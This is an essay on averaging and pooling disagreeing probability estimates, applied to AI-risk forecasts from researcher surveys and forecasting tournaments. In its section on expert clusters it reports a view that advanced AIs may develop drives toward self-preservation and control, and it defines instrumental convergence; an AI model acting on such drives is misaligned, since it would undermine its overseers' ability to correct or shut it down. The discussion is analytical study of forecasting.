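Estimates of AI risk often multiply the chance that advanced AI arrives by some date by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose Ann gives 80% for the first step and 50% for the second, for a total of 40%. Ben gives 20% and 90%, for a total of 18%. The average of their totals is 29%. If you average each step and then multiply, you get 50% × 70% = 35%.

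The two methods give different weights to Ann's and Ben's opinions about danger. If the total risk is 29% and AI has a 50% chance of arriving, the risk if it does arrive is 58%. That is closer to Ann's 50% than to Ben's 90%, because Ann thinks AI is four times as likely to arrive as Ben does, so her opinion about the danger counts four times as much. Averaging each step separately gives both opinions equal weight.

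Jehle and Fitelson found the same problem in their example, where averaging before learning that something is true gave a different result from averaging afterwards. Ann and Ben will put the risk of catastrophe at 58% if they average everything now and then learn that AI has arrived, but at 70% if they wait until it arrives to average. Jehle and Fitelson also show that averaging can reverse something both people agree on. In their example, each person thinks that learning p would make q slightly less likely, but after they average, learning p raises the probability of q from 0.55 to 0.59.

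To choose between 58% and 70%, you have to decide which claims Ann and Ben are peers about. If you think one of them is right about the whole subject, 58% is correct, because once AI arrives you should trust Ann, who expected it, more than Ben, who didn't. If you think being good at predicting dates has little to do with being good at judging danger, 70% is better, because you should still trust them equally about danger.

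That is harder than it sounds, because people can be peers about a combined claim without being peers about its parts. Jehle and Fitelson give an example they credit to Christensen. You and a friend might be equally good at identifying flying animals and flying mammals, because you can both recognize a bat. But your friend might know all about mammals in general, while you aren't sure whether whales are mammals. Similarly, you could regard someone as a peer about whether AI will arrive soon and cause a catastrophe, but not about how dangerous it would be if it did arrive.

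Geometric pooling solves part of the problem. If Ann and Ben use it to combine their credences in all three outcomes (no advanced AI, AI with a catastrophe, and AI without one), they get a 75% risk of catastrophe given AI, whether they pool before or after AI arrives. But the overall risk still depends on how they divide up the question. It is about 28% if they pool only their estimates of the overall risk, 35% if they pool the three outcomes, and 37.5% if they pool each step separately and multiply the results.

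Jehle and Fitelson find that a rule can be compatible with Bayesian learning if it only has to come close to the average. In their example, the allowed error must be more than 1/16, or about six percentage points, and in some others it must be more than ten points. Peers who use such a rule can't always end up with the same credence and also move equally far. McCutcheon, in *Difference-splitting and the Equal Weight View*, points out that Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference in some special cases, so averaging might still be useful as a rule of thumb. An error of six points may be tolerable when the estimates are around 50%, but many people's estimates of AI risk are smaller than that error.

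### Averaging dates

Suppose one forecaster is certain that advanced AI will arrive in about 2030, and another is certain that it will arrive in about 2060. Averaging their dates gives 2045, which both of them think is wrong. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of about 2030 and a 50% chance of about 2060. The second result is much better for planning, because someone who prepared for 2045 would be fifteen years late or fifteen years early, depending on which forecaster was right.

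The geometric rule does badly here. Suppose each forecaster's credences form a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. Geometric pooling then gives an equally narrow bell curve centred on 2045, so you would become almost certain of a date that neither forecaster takes seriously. When two people are thirty years apart and each allows for an error of only a few years, at least one of them is probably wrong about how AI progress works, and averaging the probabilities keeps open the possibility that either one is right. Geometric pooling might make sense if the forecasters were like two slightly faulty instruments measuring the same thing.

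### When an average is too cautious

Averages can also fail when people nearly agree, as in Christensen's case of peers with credences of 0.92 and 0.91. In another version, two doctors independently work out the dose of a drug and reach the same answer, one with 97% confidence and the other with 96%. The average is 96.5%, but both should end up more than 97% confident.

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule that gives this result. If two peers have credences p and q, both should move to

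pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

For the doctors, this rule multiplies odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, which gives a probability of about 0.999. It treats the two doctors alike, so it is as much an "equal weight" rule as the average is. It also gives the same result in whatever order you meet your peers, unlike an average that you update one peer at a time.

| Two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying the odds |
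|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 60% | 62% | 73% |
| 50% and 1% | 25.5% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 97% and 96% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |

Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for full Bayesian updating. In its simple form, it assumes that the peers have independent evidence and respond to it equally reliably. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. If you already have that evidence, you count it twice. You also count evidence twice if your peers have already learned each other's opinions and updated on them. Suppose your credence is 0.8 and two peers independently have credences of 0.6. The rule takes you to 0.9. But if the peers updated on each other before you met them, it takes you to 0.95, although there is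 no new evidence.

The rule also treats 50% as the neutral point, so someone who says 50% has given you no evidence, and estimates of 50% and 1% combine to 1%. A neutral point of 50% makes little sense for AI catastrophe, where many people would say that 50% is alarmingly high. If ten people each put the risk at 10%, the rule gives about one in 3.5 billion. Easwaran and colleagues allow for other neutral points, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose two people would both have said 1% before looking into AI risk, and independent evidence then took each of them up to 10%. Their combined evidence should take them to 55%, but a neutral point of 50% would give 1.2%.

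Two people who both say 10% might be justified in moving to a much higher number, a much lower one, or staying at 10%. It depends on where they started and how much of their evidence they share, and you can't learn either from their estimates alone.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

The best-known estimates of what experts think come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who publish at top AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its newest survey, from 2024. AI Impacts sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The 2023 results show how much the "expert view" depends on the question and on how you summarise the answers.

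On timelines, the survey asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Other participants were asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. That forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly wording affects answers. No pooling rule can fix this, because the problem is in the answers being pooled.

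A single median year leaves out much of the information in a forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points instead. Experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

The survey also asked what probability researchers gave to "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question, and their median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Since half of them said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The median would still have been 5% if everyone in the upper half had said 6%. AI Impacts asked about outcomes this bad in four ways, and the median was 5%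 for three of the questions and 10% for the other.

Some researchers object to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that they are written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including Dietterich, who declined to take part. If many others declined for the same reason, the published figures are probably too high. But about six in seven didn't respond, and many of them may just have been busy.

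Suppose you set these problems aside and treat all 1,321 respondents as peers. If you think one of them has the right probability but you don't know which, your estimate should be the mean, 16.2%. If you think they have all misjudged the same evidence to different degrees, an estimate closer to the median, 5%, makes more sense. Giving everyone equal weight is compatible with both, even though the mean is more than three times the median.

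## Who counts as a peer on AI risk

A survey average gives every respondent the same weight. The equal weight view requires this only for people you regard as peers, so you have to decide who your peers are before you can apply it to AI risk. That decision also affects how plausible the view is, because it seems to have an unbelievable consequence if you have a great many peers.

Elga raises an objection to his own view, which he calls the problem of spinelessness. On any tricky question, people who seem as clever and well informed as you hold a wide range of positions. If you weigh them all equally, you'll have to think that each position, including your own, is unlikely to be right, and you'll usually have to suspend judgement. The same goes for almost every controversy in politics, philosophy and science, so the view seems to require you to give up any convictions you have about them.

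### Ann and Beth

He answers that you have fewer peers on contested questions than you might suppose. If you and a friend disagree about 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge her reliability by her training and past results in mathematics, neither of which depends on what the product is.

Take Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights figure prominently in the correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong if they disagree about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on this question, and the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion the same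 weight as her own. If Beth has been wrong often enough on related questions, Ann should even become more confident when she learns that Beth disagrees.

Elga argues that his view doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement about the whole cluster of issues she and Beth dispute. You might object that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those too, and that she should set aside the whole cluster as one big disagreement. Elga thinks that if she did, she would have no definite opinion of Beth left, so his view gives no verdict about the cluster. Similarly, you can set aside the tabloids when you judge Jennifer Lopez, but not the fact that the Earth exists. Ann may admire Beth's mathematics and her taste in films, but Ann's ethical outlook already bears on whether those talents make someone a good judge of ethics.

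This means Ann does not have to give up her opinion, but it does little to support it. If she has no definite view of Beth's reliability once she sets the cluster aside, she presumably has no definite view of her own reliability either.

Elga also considers the objection that his policy lets people listen only to those who already agree with them. He replies that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind. His rule covers only how far the disagreement itself should move you when you don't know the other person's reasons, or know them and don't find them compelling. He adds that people don't agree with their political or scientific clique on everything. A friend who differs from you a little on related issues may be nearly your peer, and then you should move a fair bit, much further than most people do. Still, he accepts that in practice you will defer most to people whose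 views on related questions resemble yours. That is uncomfortable, because if your whole circle has made the same mistake, you will discount the people best placed to point it out.

Christensen is more willing to accept the loss of confidence. He points out that peers rarely disagree about large parts of mathematics, science and everyday life. Disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at responding to it, and confidence in those areas is usually misplaced anyway. He accepts that if half of the philosophical peers who read his paper carefully remain unconvinced, and he has no independent reason to think they are the ones missing something, he should become less sure of its conclusions. He grants that research may go better when people are irrationally attached to their pet hypotheses, but denies that this makes the attachment rational.

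### What the two sides disagree about

People who are alarmed about AI and people who aren't can each use Elga's argument to dismiss the other side. Whether they should do so depends on how closely the dispute about AI risk resembles the one about abortion.

There is some evidence that it does. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of linked beliefs. People in one think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other expect advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Someone in either cluster can think a person in the other is wrong about a whole set of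 related questions, much as Ann thinks Beth is.

But the clusters are looser than political parties. Field links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, a threshold low enough that many people could hold mixed views, and 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many respondents therefore probably have near-peers, in Elga's sense, on the other side.

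Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. 63% of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Kelly's definition of a peer requires equal exposure to the arguments, so alarmed people have a reason to deny that many sceptics are their peers. Sceptics have a weaker reason of the same kind, because the safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning.

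Neither reason is very strong. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and 90% of the people Field emailed didn't respond. The causation may also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. And people can know a field's vocabulary better than their critics do and still be wrong about its subject, as astrologers are.

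The subject of a dispute also affects how well the two sides can judge each other. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show, had said about AI. It paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one, identified the premises on which the two arguments differed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. About 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. The method covers only what people said, or what the models inferred they had left unsaid, so it could miss some conflicts of values. Even so, the result suggests that AI risk is less bound up with people's moral outlook than abortion is. An alarmed person and a sceptic should therefore have more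 common ground for judging each other, such as their past success in predicting technology.

One of their comparisons also exposes a weakness in Elga's argument. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues found seven points on which the two men's arguments diverge, but four of these follow from a fifth, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If you side with Yampolskiy on that, you will think LeCun wrong about all five. Counting these as five separate signs of bad judgement would be unfair, since in your view he has made one mistake and reasoned consistently from it. Ann may be judging Beth unfairly in the same way. Anyone who would demote a person for being wrong about many related questions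 should first check how many of the disagreements are independent.

### Whether track records can settle it

A record of accurate predictions seems like the ideal way to decide who is a peer, because you can check it without assuming anything about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI and other possible threats to humanity. The others were superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead.

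From June to October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so for distant dates the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median estimates of the risk from AI:

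| Risk from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives higher figures for extinction by 2100, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but these cover extinction from any cause, and the expert figure includes forecasts from experts in other fields.

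The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as good Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. Some participants later blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments slowly with mostly anonymous teammates.

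A poor format might explain why nobody was persuaded, but not why people failed to split the difference, which only requires knowing the other side's number and regarding them as peers. Either the participants didn't see each other as peers on AI, as Elga would predict, or they did and ignored what the equal weight view implies. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

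Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as much) arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so most of the dispute is about what such an AI would do.

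By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own fields. The two groups therefore look like peers on average, but Elga defines a peer relative to a particular question. On AI, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so more. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

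On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results mostly reflect one fact, that AI systems improved faster than people expected. The fair odds in the experts' favour are therefore probably much closer to the ratio for a single test than to the odds of about 65 to 1 you get by multiplying all four ratios together.

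Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, but there the experts' forecasts were less accurate. For instance, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be a field that did progress rapidly.

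The experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to give their timelines more weight, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about whether the resulting systems will kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. A comment on the institute's announcement also quotes the tournament's report as finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same predictions for the next few years, their accuracy over those years can't show which of them is the better judge of 2100.

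Reciprocal scores don't solve this either. In both groups, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, which could favour the sceptics. The superforecasters also scored better overall, but Hadshar explains that this was only because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so the scores may partly measure how well they know each other.

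### When opinions are not independent

If you decide that you have 99 peers, the equal weight view gives your own careful thinking about a hundredth of the total weight, which strikes many people as absurd. Elga accepts this result. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you all agree on an answer different from yours, you should be extremely confident that they are right. The mathematics behind this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each of 99 people has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

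Elga specifies that the 99 must have assessed the question independently, which is an important condition. Kelly illustrates it with a remark by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers of Cohen's generation who studied at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those true by virtue of meaning) and synthetic ones, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. Kelly's point is that a student who believes something because the teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. This holds even if the student is sensible to follow the teacher, who may well be the better judge. Similarly, if you know that two people will always react to evidence in the same way, their agreement gives you no more evidence than one of their opinions would, even if neither copies the other.

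A standard formula shows how quickly the value of numbers falls. Suppose n people's errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the group's average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one person. With independent errors it would be 1/n times. So the group is worth

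n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With 99 people and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about 3.3. Adding more people barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r.

Nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts about 2100, but there are reasons to think it isn't small. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and the superforecasters have a community of their own. If the correlation within each group were 0.3, the 88 superforecasters who estimated extinction risk from AI would count as about 3.2 independent people, and the 29 AI experts as about 3.1. The fact that there are three times as many superforecasters is therefore not a good reason to side with them.

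In the accuracy check, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, so their errors must have been at least partly independent. That is a good argument for deferring to a group's median on AI timelines over your own hunch. But the median didn't beat a formula that extended current trends. On the AI tests, nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, and taking the median doesn't correct that kind of error.

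Deference makes opinions less independent, and the double-counting that worries Lewis gets worse when many people defer to the same person. Suppose a prominent writer puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and nine readers who would each have said 2% regard the writer as a peer and move to 26%. A newcomer who averages the ten published figures gets 28.4%, but the ten people's estimates before they heard from one another average 6.8%.

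Lewis's remedy is for people to publish their own impressions instead of their all-things-considered beliefs. This would give the newcomer the lower figure, but it removes only copied numbers. If the nine readers also learned most of what they know about AI risk from the same writer's essays, their impressions will share the writer's mistakes.
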